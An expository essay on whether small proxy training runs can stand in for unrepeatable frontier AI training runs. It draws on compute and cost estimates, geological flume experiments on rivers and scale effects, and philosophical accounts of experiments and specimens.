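# Small training runs as surrogate experiments for frontier AI training runs

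## Why the largest training runs are studied through smaller ones

Developers train an AI language model by having computers process a very large body of text and adjust the model until it predicts that text well. One complete training process is called a training run. The largest runs occupy tens of thousands of specialized chips, and a developer does each of them only once. So to learn which data and settings such a run should use, or why the finished model behaves as it does, researchers usually have to experiment on much smaller runs and extrapolate from the results.

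Below, a *frontier run* means a training run at or near the largest scale of its time. A *proxy run* follows a scaled-down version of a larger run's recipe and uses far less computation. Geologists face the same problem in studying rivers. They cannot rerun a river's history, so some of them build small rivers in laboratory tanks.

### What happens in a training run

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. It takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The parameters start with random values, so the first predictions are useless. The training program takes a batch of text, compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually came next, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with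 new batches until the data or the budget runs out.

The *loss* measures a model's error. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one in a hundred gives 4.6, and certainty in the right token gives zero. The average over many tokens is called the *pretraining loss*, after the main stage of training on general text, and lower is better. Users care about whether the model can write a program or answer a medical question rather than about its loss, so researchers test such abilities with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

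A person has to choose the *hyperparameters* before training, because the training program does not adjust them. They include the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, and the batch size, which sets how much text goes into a step. The *random seed*, also chosen beforehand, is a number that starts the random-number generator and so determines the initial parameter values and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with slightly different models and scores, so comparing just one run with another can mislead.

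*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *training recipe* for every part of training that the developer controls, including the architecture (the model's internal layout), the data and the seeds. The recipe determines the model and its scores, apart from some uncontrolled random variation.

### The size of the gap

Researchers measure the size of a run by its *compute*, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A simple rule gives a good estimate:

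compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. As a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which adds four. How well the rule fits depends on which parameters one counts. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) makes it exact by leaving out the input table that turns tokens into numbers, which requires no operations, and by allowing for attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, which requires more operations on longer texts.

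By the rule, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^9 × 10^11, or 6 × 10^20, operations. Developers seldom publish the figure for their largest runs, so it has to be estimated. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a question put to forecasters in September 2025, gives about 5 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 4, the largest estimate at that date. The estimate comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the computing behind AI models. By this estimate, Grok 4 took about 800,000 times as many operations as the smaller run.

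Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on xAI's Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $490 million, but warns that xAI's public statements are often vague and the uncertainty is large. Dividing both figures by the ratio of 800,000 gives roughly 300 chip-hours and $600 for the billion-parameter run, assuming the chips work equally efficiently in both cases. A server with eight H100s would finish it in about a day and a half.

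The real gap is probably wider by now. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, but it finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. One year of growth at that rate after Grok 4 would put the largest run above 10^27 operations and the ratio in the millions.

The same rule explains why small runs appeal to researchers. Developers usually increase the training data in proportion to the model's size, so a model ten times larger takes about a hundred times the compute to train. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run with 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million. Their 4-million-parameter models train in under an hour on a single chip. At that size, a researcher can try hundreds of combinations of settings and repeat the interesting ones with new random seeds.

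### In what sense a frontier run is unrepeatable

A developer who kept the files and settings for a large training run could repeat it. The obstacle is the price, which has risen steeply. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the final run for the most compute-intensive models has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. They put the run for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at $40 million. That figure counts only the value the chips lost during the run. They estimate that buying the hardware cost about $800 million, so a laboratory without such a cluster could not have repeated the run for $40 million.

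Even a laboratory that owns enough chips for a very large run needs them for other work. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, one such run would probably have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and OpenAI needs those chips to serve users and run experiments.

One repetition would not settle much anyway. Suppose a developer wants to know whether adding mathematical texts to the data improves reasoning. König and colleagues define the effect of such a change as a difference between two averages:

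effect = (average outcome with the change) − (average outcome without it)

Both averages use the same underlying recipe and are taken over the random variation between runs. To estimate them directly, the developer would need several frontier runs with the mathematical texts and several without. Using five of each to answer this one question would cost $4.9 billion, based on the estimated cost of training Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on all its research and development compute in 2024. König and colleagues accordingly describe frontier design decisions as decisions about models that "can only be trained once".

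In practice a frontier run happens only once, and even a very rich experimenter could repeat it only approximately, because staff can change the data, code or settings while the run is under way. If the loss suddenly jumps, for instance, they may return to a saved copy of the model, lower the learning rate and skip the text that came just before the jump. The recipe for the final model then includes unplanned decisions made in response to events in that particular run. The same jump might never occur in a rerun with a different seed, and it is unclear what the staff should do in that case.

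### How much compute goes to experiments

Developers therefore have good reason to spend heavily before the final run begins. Lourie and colleagues write that experiments account for most of the cost of developing a model, but the two studies they cite support a somewhat weaker claim.

In the older of the two, Cottier and colleagues assume that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of the final run, including experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and later fine-tuning. Everything besides the final run would then take between a sixth and three quarters of the total. They based this range on what was known about GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM (three large models from 2020 to 2022) and about Meta's computing infrastructure in general. The range is an input to their cost model and does not show that experiments take most of the compute.

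Better evidence came when two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their compute spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared these disclosures with the estimated cost of each company's released models. Final runs took 22.6 percent of research and development compute spending at MiniMax, 12.3 percent at Z.ai, and 9.6 percent at OpenAI in 2024. The companies differ greatly in size (OpenAI spent $5 billion, Z.ai $216 million and MiniMax $141 million), so the low share at all three is more persuasive than three data points would otherwise be.

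The individual percentages are uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without that model family, the share falls to about 12 percent. OpenAI's percentage is based on documents that investors saw in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year, and Epoch AI had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread its research costs over.

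The spending outside final runs covers experiments at various scales, but also synthetic data generation, basic research, and the training of models that the companies never released. Denain and Wu also count dollars rather than operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because jobs fail and machines sit idle, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the operations than of the spending. The evidence shows that final runs are a minority of the spending at three companies, but nobody has published how much of the rest goes to proxy runs.

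Spending on final runs and on experiments can also move in opposite directions. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final run than the earlier GPT-4.5, but probably more in total when experiments are included, because OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

### Planning a run and explaining one

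The *historical sciences*, such as geology, paleontology and archaeology, study particular past events that cannot be repeated. Scientists use the traces those events left to work out, for example, why a group of animals died out or whether ice once covered the whole Earth. A book by the philosopher Adrian Currie, reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, defends the prospects of these sciences against the pessimistic view that scientists have only traces to go on, are unlikely to find many more, and cannot manufacture new evidence as experimenters can. Currie denies all three claims. Better theories of how past events leave traces can help scientists learn more from a trace, and scientists can also learn from stand-ins, such as analogous cases, models and simulations. A *surrogate experiment* is an experiment on a stand-in, done to learn about a system that one cannot experiment on.

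The reviewer accepts most of this but doubts that it puts historical scientists in as good a position as experimental ones, who can use the same tools and do so when they find themselves in "unlucky situations". Frontier training is such a situation. With models of a few million parameters, machine learning is an experimental science, because runs cost little and can be repeated nearly without limit. At the frontier it is closer to a historical science, although the traces are unusually good. A developer can keep the record of the loss, copies of the model saved during training, and the finished model, which anyone with access can test as often as they like. But the developer can't tell from these how the run would have gone with other data.

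Proxy runs serve two purposes here, and each calls for a different kind of evidence. The first is planning. Before the frontier run, a developer trains small models with several learning rates or data mixtures and uses the results to choose among them. The choice must *transfer*, that is, hold for the large run as well. The frontier run is only a partial check on this. If the developer used the small runs to forecast the large run's loss, the frontier run will soon show whether the forecast was right. But the developer makes that run only with the chosen option, so no one learns whether a rejected data mixture would have done better at full scale. A company may be content with a good model even though its proxy runs ranked the options wrongly.

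The second purpose is to explain a run that has already happened. Suppose a finished model is surprisingly good at arithmetic, and someone suspects a collection of textbooks in its data. They can train small models with and without the textbooks and see whether the difference appears. The full-scale result is already known, but the same frontier run without the textbooks was never done and won't be. The small runs can show that textbooks are able to produce such an effect. Showing that they did so in this model also requires evidence from the large run's traces, such as whether its saved copies improved at arithmetic after the textbooks came up in training.

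Explanation is also harder for outsiders, because they must know a training recipe to scale it down into a proxy run. König and colleagues point out that developers of proprietary models routinely keep even the number of parameters secret, and that the training data mixture is often missing for models whose parameters anyone can download. A researcher outside the company may therefore have to guess the recipe before scaling it down.

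## Rivers and landscapes in laboratory tanks

Geologists have built small rivers and deltas indoors for more than a century. They usually use a *flume*, a trough or shallow tray with a bed of sediment, a water supply at one end and an outlet at the other. The experimenter chooses the slope, sediment and flow, and can watch changes in hours or days that take far longer in a natural river.

Kleinhans, van Dijk and colleagues (2014) point out in *Quantifiable effectiveness of experimental scaling of river- and delta morphodynamics and stratigraphy* that flume experiments, unlike computer simulations, use real water and sand, so the experimenter does not have to decide which physical processes to write into equations. But some properties of water and sand do not shrink with the tank, and much of the science of these experiments concerns the resulting problems.

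### A river in a tray

One of the flumes Kleinhans and colleagues used was a tray roughly 5 by 1.2 meters, long enough for about two bends. Water and sediment entered at the upper end and left over a fixed weir at the lower end. In some runs the water came in at an angle, which pushed the current toward one bank so a bend could start there. A camera above the tray photographed the bed, and dye showed where the water was deep.

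The team varied the sediment, the amount of water and the plant cover. In fine sand of nearly uniform size, the water dug many holes but formed no clear channel. In sand of mixed sizes, it cut a channel with two gentle bends, which grew until they reached the walls of the tray. With much less water, the channel was smaller, and the current cut across the bends before they had grown that far. Silt in the incoming sediment started to build a floodplain and narrowed the channel somewhat, but with a lot of silt the channel hardly moved sideways. Alfalfa seedlings, standing in for riverside vegetation, also held the channel in place and made its bends shorter and sharper.

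Bank strength therefore largely determines what kind of river appears, but nobody has a convenient theory for scaling it down, so the team measured it in an even smaller experiment. *From nature to lab* (Kleinhans, Van Dijk and colleagues, 2010) describes an early version. The team placed a block of sediment 32.5 centimeters long, 10 wide and 2 thick in a steady stream that struck it at 45 degrees, and used a computer to trace the retreating bank in photographs. They tested most sediment mixtures at least three times.

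In the later tests, Kleinhans and colleagues compared mixtures by how long the water took to remove half of the block. The stream broke through plain mixed sand in less than half an hour. A layer of silt 1.5 to 2 millimeters thick on top of the sand raised the half-removal time to between two and three hours. Bentonite, a sticky clay, had a much stronger effect. Adding 1.5 percent by volume halved the erosion and 3 percent stopped it, so with slightly too much clay, an experimental river cannot shift its course.

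### Matching the forces

Shrinking everything by the same factor does not usually produce an informative model, for a reason Galileo gave in 1638. If an animal grew to ten times its height with the same proportions, its weight would rise a thousandfold but the cross-section of its bones only a hundredfold, so it would need stronger bones to stand up.

The remedy is *dynamical scaling*, which means building the model so that the ratios of the governing forces equal those in the full-size system. The two then behave the same way, apart from size and speed. The geologist M. King Hubbert brought the method into the geosciences in the 1930s. *Taming the Tyranny of Scales*, Bokulich's philosophical study of modeling in the geosciences, recounts how Hubbert used it to solve the old puzzle of how an Earth of hard rock could have folded repeatedly as if it were soft. He imagined the Earth with lengths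 reduced by a factor of 10^7 and with one minute standing for 10 million years, a factor of about 10^13. For material that deforms slowly under its own weight, with density and gravity unchanged, viscosity has to fall by the product of those factors, 10^20. On that scale, rock has about the consistency of "very soft mud or pancake batter". A geologist can therefore study mountain building on a table with a suitably soft material.

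Rivers are more difficult, because several forces matter at once and the experimenter normally has to use water. Two ratios are especially important. The *Froude number* compares the inertia of the moving water with gravity, and the *Reynolds number* compares inertia with viscosity, the internal friction of the fluid:

Froude number = U / √(gL)

Reynolds number = UL / ν

Here U is the flow's speed, L is a length such as its depth, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and ν is the kinematic viscosity, about 10^-6 square meters per second for water at room temperature. One example is a 1:100 scale model of a river that is 1 meter deep and flows at 1 meter per second.

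| | Depth | Speed | Froude number | Reynolds number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 1 m | 1 m/s | 0.32 | 1,000,000 |
| Model with the same Froude number | 1 cm | 0.1 m/s | 0.32 | 1,000 |
| Model with the same Reynolds number | 1 cm | 100 m/s | 320 | 1,000,000 |

Because the Froude number divides speed by the square root of length, water in a model 100 times smaller must flow 10 times slower to keep the number the same. The Reynolds number, which is proportional to speed times depth, then falls by a factor of 1,000. To keep the Reynolds number of a river 1 meter deep that flows at 1 meter per second, the water in the model would have to flow at 100 meters per second through a channel 1 centimeter deep. A liquid a thousand times less viscous than water would keep both numbers the same, but few liquids are less viscous than water. Some experimenters put models in a centrifuge to increase the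 effective gravity, but matching both numbers with water would take a million times normal gravity.

Engineers usually match the Froude number and let the Reynolds number fall, because viscosity matters little as long as the flow remains turbulent. In natural channels, that requires a Reynolds number above about 2,000. The Froude-matched model in the table is below this value, so its flow would probably be smooth, or *laminar*, while the river's is turbulent. An experimenter can restore turbulence by running the water at 0.25 meters per second, which raises the Reynolds number to 2,500 and the Froude number to 0.8. The Froude number then no longer matches the river's, but it is still below 1, the value at which the flow becomes *supercritical*, too fast for waves to travel upstream. Experimenters therefore often give up on equal ratios and try to keep the model in the same regime as the river.

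A *scale effect* is a difference between a model and its target that arises only because their sizes differ. Surface tension causes some scale effects. A common rule is that surface tension becomes negligible when the Weber number, the ratio of inertia to surface tension, exceeds 10. The river's Weber number is nearly 14,000, but the Froude-matched model's is only 1.4. Kleinhans and colleagues consider this rule too crude because it doesn't give the size of the effect or how far it extends. They calculate that surface tension disturbs water over a distance of about 2.7 millimeters, so it matters mainly in water a few millimeters deep, around plant stems or large grains that stick out.

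### Why sediment cannot simply be shrunk

A hundredfold reduction would shrink sand grains 0.4 millimeters across to 4 micrometers, about the boundary between silt and clay. Particles that fine stick together through electrical and molecular attraction, which hardly affects sand, so the miniature sand would behave like mud. Reusing the clay from a natural riverbank doesn't work either, as Kleinhans and colleagues noted in 2010, because the clay is as strong as in the field while the current in the flume is much weaker.

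Experimenters therefore use grains that are too coarse for the scale, and these are harder to move. How readily the flow moves sediment depends on depth times slope, divided by grain size. In one comparison by Kleinhans and colleagues, the laboratory river is 160 times shallower than the natural gravel river, but its grains are only 66 times smaller. The laboratory slope has to be 2.4 times steeper (160/66) for the grains to move as readily. Exaggerating the model's depth or using lightweight plastic grains also helps, though each changes the shape of the bed in other ways.

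Fine sand causes another problem even when it does not stick together. A thin layer of water close to the bed has no turbulence. If the grains are small enough to lie entirely within this layer, the bed is *hydraulically smooth*, and the flow digs ripples or holes whose size has little to do with the depth of the channel. The 2010 paper includes a photograph of one such hole, a few centimeters deep under a few millimeters of water. This happened in the uniform sand in the tray. Mixed sand avoids the problem because its coarsest grains break up the smooth layer, while its average grain remains small enough to move.

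Instruments can also be wrong for the scale. Engineers normally measure soil strength by pressing on a sample and shearing it. The lightest load that Kleinhans and colleagues could use reliably corresponded to a bank more than a meter high, but their laboratory banks were only about a centimeter high. They could learn little about such small banks from these tests, so they relied on the eroding block.

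### Why small rivers resemble large ones anyway

In a 2009 review that Bokulich discusses at length, the geologist Chris Paola and colleagues concluded that these experiments work surprisingly well, even though they fall far short of dynamical scaling and most should fail by its strict rules. Channels and deltas that form in tanks resemble natural ones in both their patterns and how they move. Paola and colleagues called this the "unreasonable effectiveness" of the experiments, after the physicist Eugene Wigner's phrase about mathematics in the natural sciences. They proposed that geologists spend less effort on formal scaling and more on *natural scale independence*, the tendency of some processes to work in much the same way across a range of sizes. They gave three reasons why a process might have this property.

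The first is self-similarity, where part of a system resembles the whole. Victor Sapozhnikov and Efi Foufoula-Georgiou measured it in braided rivers, which consist of many channels that split and rejoin around bars of sediment. A small part of such a river has the same statistical pattern as a larger part if its length and width are stretched by different factors, and it also changes over time in a statistically similar way. Paola and colleagues inferred from this that a small braided river in a tank should resemble a large one in nature. This is reasonable within the range of sizes over which the pattern repeats, but the measurements don't support it outside that range.

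Different physics can also produce the same result. Eric Lajeunesse and colleagues made tiny channels with laminar flow and found bed shapes that people had attributed to turbulence. The shapes agree because, in both kinds of flow, the shape of the bed affects the force of the water on it in a similar way, and that force has a similar effect on the movement of sediment. However, laminar and turbulent flows obey different laws of friction, so the shapes differ in size and take different times to develop. Such an experiment can therefore provide evidence about which shapes appear, but not about how fast they grow.

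The third possibility is that large-scale behavior depends little on small-scale details. Most violations of dynamical scaling in a landscape tank are in how water moves around individual grains. If the spread of a delta depends only on some general property of the flow, such as its ability to carry sediment, then errors in these details have little effect on it.

All three explanations are plausible, but similar patterns are weak evidence of similar processes. The evidence is weaker still if the experimenter adjusted the tank until the pattern appeared. Kleinhans and colleagues report that researchers chose most of the materials for such experiments by trial and error, and that many trials yielded nothing of interest. If someone adds silt until a channel meanders, the meandering is not an independent test of the tank, and a feature that nobody adjusted for would be a better one.

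### Two tests of the claim

Kleinhans and colleagues tried to put numbers on the resemblance with a theory of *bars*, the mounds of sediment that form in a channel. Bars on alternate sides of a channel favor bends, and several side by side produce a braided river. The theory compares two distances: how far downstream the bed takes to recover from a disturbance, and how far the flow takes. Their ratio decides whether bars die out or multiply:

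ratio = (2g/π²) × (W/h)² × f(θ) / C²

W/h is the channel's width divided by its depth, f(θ) is a function of how mobile the sediment is, and C is the Chézy coefficient, which is higher when the bed resists the flow less. When the team entered typical values for a natural gravel river and a laboratory one, the predicted relation between this ratio and the bars' behavior was practically identical for both.

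The team used a Chézy coefficient of 40 for the laboratory river and 28 for the natural one, with the same sediment mobility. For both rivers to have the same ratio, the equation requires W/h to be about 1.4 (40/28) times as large in the laboratory, close to the "about 1.5" that the team reports. A tank river with the same proportions as the natural one would therefore tend to form different bars.

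This calculation assumes that the theory holds at both scales, so it cannot test the theory. To do that, the team measured the spacing of the bends in one of their runs with mixed sand. The spacing agreed reasonably well with the theory when they assumed that sediment transport rises with the tenth power of the flow speed, a value that other researchers had recommended for gravel rivers. This single comparison is encouraging, but the predicted spacing depends heavily on the power used. When grains barely move, as they did here, they respond very sharply to small changes in the flow, and the true power is uncertain.

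Small experiments are a much less reliable guide to debris flows, which are fast slides of rock, mud and water. Iverson (2015), in *Scaling and design of landslide and debris-flow experiments*, found that viscosity and cohesion, which resist motion, have too much influence in miniature flows, and that the pressure of the water between the grains has too little. That pressure can carry part of the debris's weight and so reduce friction between the grains, which lets a natural flow travel farther. According to Iverson, the divergence between miniature and natural flows grows with the cube of the thickness of the moving mass, so a tenfold increase in thickness makes it a thousand times greater.

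Debris flows also lack a convenient speed for the Froude number. An experimenter can measure and scale a river's typical speed, but a debris flow accelerates from rest, and its speed is part of what the experimenter is trying to find out.

Iverson's result limits how far the optimism of Paola and colleagues extends, but it does not refute their claim, which was only that some processes are independent of scale over some range. The two cases probably differ because a braided river in a tank can keep its pattern even when the flow around each grain is unrealistic, whereas in a debris flow the interaction between grains and water governs the motion of the whole mass.

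### Thresholds between kinds of river

A *threshold* is a point at which a gradual change in one quantity brings a marked change in a system's behavior. The geomorphologist Stanley Schumm argued in 1979 that river patterns have two thresholds of slope, or of stream power, the rate at which moving water expends energy. As a river's slope increases, its pattern changes from straight to meandering mostly at the first threshold and from meandering to braided mostly at the second. A small error in a model river's slope may therefore make no visible difference, or it may push the model across a threshold and produce the wrong pattern.

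Bank strength also affects the channel's pattern. In early experiments with loose sand, the banks kept eroding and the channel became braided. Other experimenters used sediment so sticky that the channel stayed narrow and sometimes did not move at all. Rivers meander only in a narrow range of bank strength between these extremes, and researchers took decades to produce a meandering river that kept moving across its floodplain in a laboratory. Some thresholds also work in only one direction, so restoring the original slope may not restore the original pattern. The experimenter then has to reproduce the order of events as well as the final conditions.

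Schumm and Robert Lichty had raised a related difficulty in 1965, when they argued that what counts as a cause in a river depends on the period under study. Over a thousand years, the average flow of water and sediment shapes the channel. Over a single year, the channel's shape is already set and determines how the water flows. The same distinction separates easy flume experiments from hard ones. If the experimenter fixes the banks, the channel's width is an input and the traditional scaling rules work well, but if the banks can erode, the width is a result that the rules no longer determine.

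### Managing scale effects

Bokulich treats these difficulties as part of a broader problem called the *tyranny of scales*. Many natural systems span a wide range of sizes and durations, different processes dominate at each scale, and the scales influence one another. On a sandy coast, waves move grains within seconds, ripples form over hours and sandbars over days, and the shoreline shifts over years to millennia. The shoreline in turn affects where sandbars can form, and the sandbars affect the ripples. No tank can reproduce all these processes with every force in proportion.

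To find out how large the scale effects are, Bokulich recommends a *scale series*, in which experimenters build the same model at several sizes and see which results change. Her example comes from the hydraulic engineer Valentin Heller and colleagues, who studied waves caused by landslides, such as the one that reached 524 meters in Lituya Bay, Alaska, in 1958. They simulated such waves with seven wave-channel models of different sizes, all with the same Froude number.

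They found that scale effects changed the maximum height of the wave by less than 2 percent if two numbers, which compare gravity with viscosity and with surface tension, stayed above certain limits. A depth of more than about 21 centimeters of ordinary water keeps both numbers above their limits, so an experimenter who only wants the wave height can avoid serious scale effects by using water that deep. But this depth may not be enough for other measurements. Heller warns, for instance, that the amount of air in a jet of water may be badly wrong in a model that gives the right discharge.

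The philosopher Chris Pincock suggested that above the limits, viscosity and surface tension become causally irrelevant to the wave. Bokulich objects that they still affect it, though by less than 2 percent, and that another study might need to account for that effect. Her description seems better because it makes clear that the acceptable error depends on the purpose of the experiment.

An experimenter who can't avoid a scale effect may be able to correct for it afterwards. For example, small models of waves striking sea walls overestimate the pressure on the wall, so Giovanni Cuomo, William Allsop and Shigeo Takahashi drew up a chart that converts the pressure in the model into the pressure on a real wall. Such a correction requires a good theoretical understanding of the error, which no one has for many landscapes.

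A third option is compensation, which means introducing one distortion to offset another. A river model with exact proportions has too much friction, so experimenters often make it deeper relative to its width. Bokulich presents this as a useful strategy, and it does help in studies of water flow and water levels. But Kleinhans and colleagues show that changing the ratio of width to depth also alters the bars, so the same distortion can spoil a study of channel patterns.

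Choosing among these options requires an idea of what matters in the river. Bokulich calls this a *conceptual model*, a description of the important parts and processes and how they affect one another. She argues that every physical model depends on an adequate one. A well-known conceptual model for rivers relates the flow of water, the supply of sediment, the size of the grains and the slope. If a drought reduces the flow, sediment accumulates and the bed rises. If plants on the hillsides hold back the soil, less sediment arrives and the river cuts downward. A geologist with this model knows which quantities to control in a tank. When an experiment goes wrong, the conceptual model may be at fault, or only the way the experimenter built it in sand and water.

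Geologists build tanks because they don't fully understand rivers, but a conceptual model can be adequate and still leave a lot for the experiments to answer, so relying on one doesn't make them circular. Kleinhans and colleagues knew that bank strength mattered but not how much silt would provide it, so they measured that. A conceptual model also helps when real materials produce effects that nobody planned for. Without some understanding of smooth and rough beds, a geologist who saw holes in fine sand might mistake them for a feature of natural rivers.

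### When geologists trust a tank

For gravel rivers, Kleinhans and colleagues replace exact scaling with three looser requirements. The flow must be turbulent and not clearly supercritical, the sediment must move, mainly along the bed rather than suspended in the water, and the bed must be hydraulically rough. A tank that meets these requirements can still have the wrong channel width, so its banks must also be strong enough to hold but weak enough to erode.

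How much a result can be trusted then depends on the question. Many experimenters want to know how plants or silt affect rivers in general, not to model a particular river, so they can compare two runs of the same size, one with plants and one without. A scale effect that is equally strong in both runs does not affect the comparison much, but one introduced by the treatment itself does. In water a few millimeters deep, surface tension pulls the water up around a plant stem and slows the current there, so the stem may trap more sediment than a full-size plant would. Part of the difference between the two runs would then come from the size of the tank.

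No single ratio converts laboratory hours in a tank to years in nature, so conclusions about time need particular care. A delta grows at a rate set by the total supply of sediment, while a river bend changes at a rate set by the sediment that moves across the channel. Even a simplification as basic as a constant flow of water is safe only for some purposes. When experimenters replaced it with alternating high and low flows, the river built a much more extensive floodplain, but the layers of sediment left in the channel hardly changed.

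Finally, geologists check a tank's results against natural rivers, theory and computer models. They can be most confident when a result also stays the same in tanks of different sizes. If scale effects are known to grow steeply with the size of the target, as in wet debris flows, results from a small tank cannot justify that confidence, and Iverson advises researchers to build the largest experiment they can.

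## What makes a small model informative about a large one

A stand-in only has to resemble its target in the respects that matter to the question being asked. For example, a river tank with sand too coarse for its scale can still show how plants affect a channel. Philosophers of science have tried to say exactly what kind of resemblance is needed. They were mostly thinking of laboratory animals, bacteria and physics experiments, but much of what they say also applies to small training runs.

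### Control and specimens

In *Why Experiments Matter*, the philosophers Currie and Levy try to explain why experiments are so powerful for testing hypotheses. Their main example is Isaac Newton's experiment on sunlight in the 1660s. The prevailing view was that white light is uniform and that colors appear when something modifies it. Newton let a beam through a hole in his window shutter and spread it into a spectrum with a prism. A hole in a screen let a small part of the spectrum through to a second prism, which threw it onto another screen. If white light were uniform, the light would land in the same place whichever part of the spectrum reached the second prism. But when Newton turned the first prism to select a different part, the light landed in a different place. He concluded that sunlight is a mixture of rays that bend by different amounts.

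The beam in Newton's room was the *object* of this experiment, the thing he manipulated. The *target*, the thing he wanted to know about, was sunlight in general.

Newton had *control* over the object, by which Currie and Levy mean isolation, manipulation and repetition. He separated the beam from other light, changed the angle of a prism while keeping everything else the same, and could do this as often as he liked. Repeating the trial at slightly different angles revealed a regular mathematical relationship between the angle of the prism and the position of the light, which a single trial could not have shown.

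But control by itself only produces knowledge about the object. To learn about the target, Newton also needed the beam to be a *specimen*, a typical instance of sunlight. Currie and Levy require it to be typical only in the *focal property*, the one the hypothesis is about, which here was the composition of the light. Sunlight seldom passes through two prisms and a pair of small holes, but doing so doesn't change its composition.

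An experimenter also needs reason to believe that the object is typical. According to Currie and Levy, that reason comes from how the experimenter obtained the object. Random sampling from a population is the cleanest method. Newton did not sample sunlight at random, but he had no reason to think that the light at his window was special or that the window altered its composition. Currie and Levy reject the popular idea that the object must be made of the same material as the target. For a hypothesis about predators, for example, an animal's way of life matters more than its chemistry.

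Making a research subject easier to control can make it less typical. Biologists breed laboratory animals for generations to make them genetically uniform, which simplifies experiments but makes the animals less like wild ones. One remedy is to keep *wild-type* lines, which also live in the laboratory but have changed less. By comparing the altered animals with these lines, biologists can measure how far the altered animals have diverged from wild ones.

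### A small model is built, not drawn

Proxy runs give the experimenter tight control. Almost nothing outside the program affects a run, and the experimenter can change one setting, keep the rest of the recipe fixed, and repeat the comparison with little compute.

It is difficult to establish that a small model is typical of frontier models. Newton's beam was a sample of the sunlight he wanted to understand, but a model with 34 million parameters is neither a piece of a frontier model nor a random pick from a population of them, since someone designed it to be small. We therefore can't appeal to unbiased sampling to argue that findings from the small model apply to frontier models.

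Currie and Levy contrast specimens with theoretical models, such as equations and computer simulations, which scientists construct to represent a target. Scientists trust a simulation because they trust the theory and assumptions that went into it. Currie (2019), in *Epistemic Optimism, Speculation, and the Historical Sciences*, calls this the contrast between "being representative" and "being a representation".

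A small language model doesn't fit neatly into either category. It is a real language model trained on real text, not a simulation programmed to follow a description of how large models behave. For a hypothesis about language models of all sizes, it is one specimen among many. Currie and Levy allow for this kind of nesting: an experiment on dogs can test a claim about mammals if the claim concerns something dogs share with other mammals. If the hypothesis is only about frontier models, the researcher has to show that small and large models share the property being studied, and whether they do may differ from one hypothesis to the next.

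A small model can be informative about a large one on one question and useless on another. Suppose a developer asks whether removing garbled web pages lowers the loss. Garbled pages interfere with a small model's learning of word frequencies, spelling and grammar. A large model has to learn the same things, so the small one is plausibly representative in this respect. Suppose the developer then asks whether adding mathematical proofs makes a model better at finding errors in long arguments. If the small model cannot follow a long argument at all, it cannot help answer this question, because it lacks the ability being studied.

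The best general reason to expect small and large models to resemble each other is that the same process shapes both. Currie (2019) discusses a similar inference in biology. Kiwis rely on smell and touch more than on sight, as nocturnal rodents do. Kiwis and rodents did not inherit this trait from a common ancestor, so biologists attribute it to the demands of life on a dark forest floor. Two models trained separately on similar text also face similar demands, which is a reason to expect them to learn some of the same things. This reasoning applies only to features that those demands explain, so it would not lead us to expect kiwis to bear live young as rodents do.

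Developers can also train models of several sizes with the unmodified recipe, much as geneticists keep a wild-type line for comparison. These baseline runs show how the models differ with size before developers test any change to the recipe. Without them, it is hard to tell whether an odd result comes from the change or from the model's small size.

### Doubts about the privilege of experiments

Some philosophers think that Currie and Levy make too much of the word "experiment". In *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, Parke (2014) argues that we can't judge how good a study's inferences are just from whether it is called an experiment or a simulation. Her main case is the biologist Richard Lenski's study of evolution. In 1988, his group started twelve genetically identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single cell and let them evolve in identical flasks. The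 populations passed 50,000 generations in 2010.

Researchers have used these bacteria to learn about very different targets. In three of the twelve populations, the mutation rate had risen about a hundredfold after 10,000 generations. Gene variants that impair DNA repair had spread because they happened to be in the same genomes as beneficial mutations. The researchers suggested that the same might happen in disease-causing *E. coli* and *Salmonella*, which are close relatives of the laboratory bacteria.

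The other inference extended from *E. coli* to the fossil record. In one population, average cell size stayed the same for 300 generations, grew by more than 25 percent over the next 100, and then stayed the same for another 300. The researchers proposed that rare beneficial mutations, each sweeping quickly through a population, might also explain some of the sudden changes seen in fossils. This inference depends on the fossil populations having lived under similar conditions, with little genetic variation left and beneficial mutations arriving one at a time, but the organisms don't have to resemble *E. coli*.

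Parke concludes that researchers should judge each inference by how well the object they study captures the features that matter for that inference. Currie and Levy can accept most of this. They say the bacteria may serve as specimens for claims about *E. coli* and as a theoretical model for claims about evolution at large, and that the inference is firmer in the first role. The dispute makes little practical difference for small training runs, because on both views the researcher has to consider the particular hypothesis being tested. But Parke's view does guard against trusting a proxy run as evidence about a frontier run just because it was a real experiment with real data.

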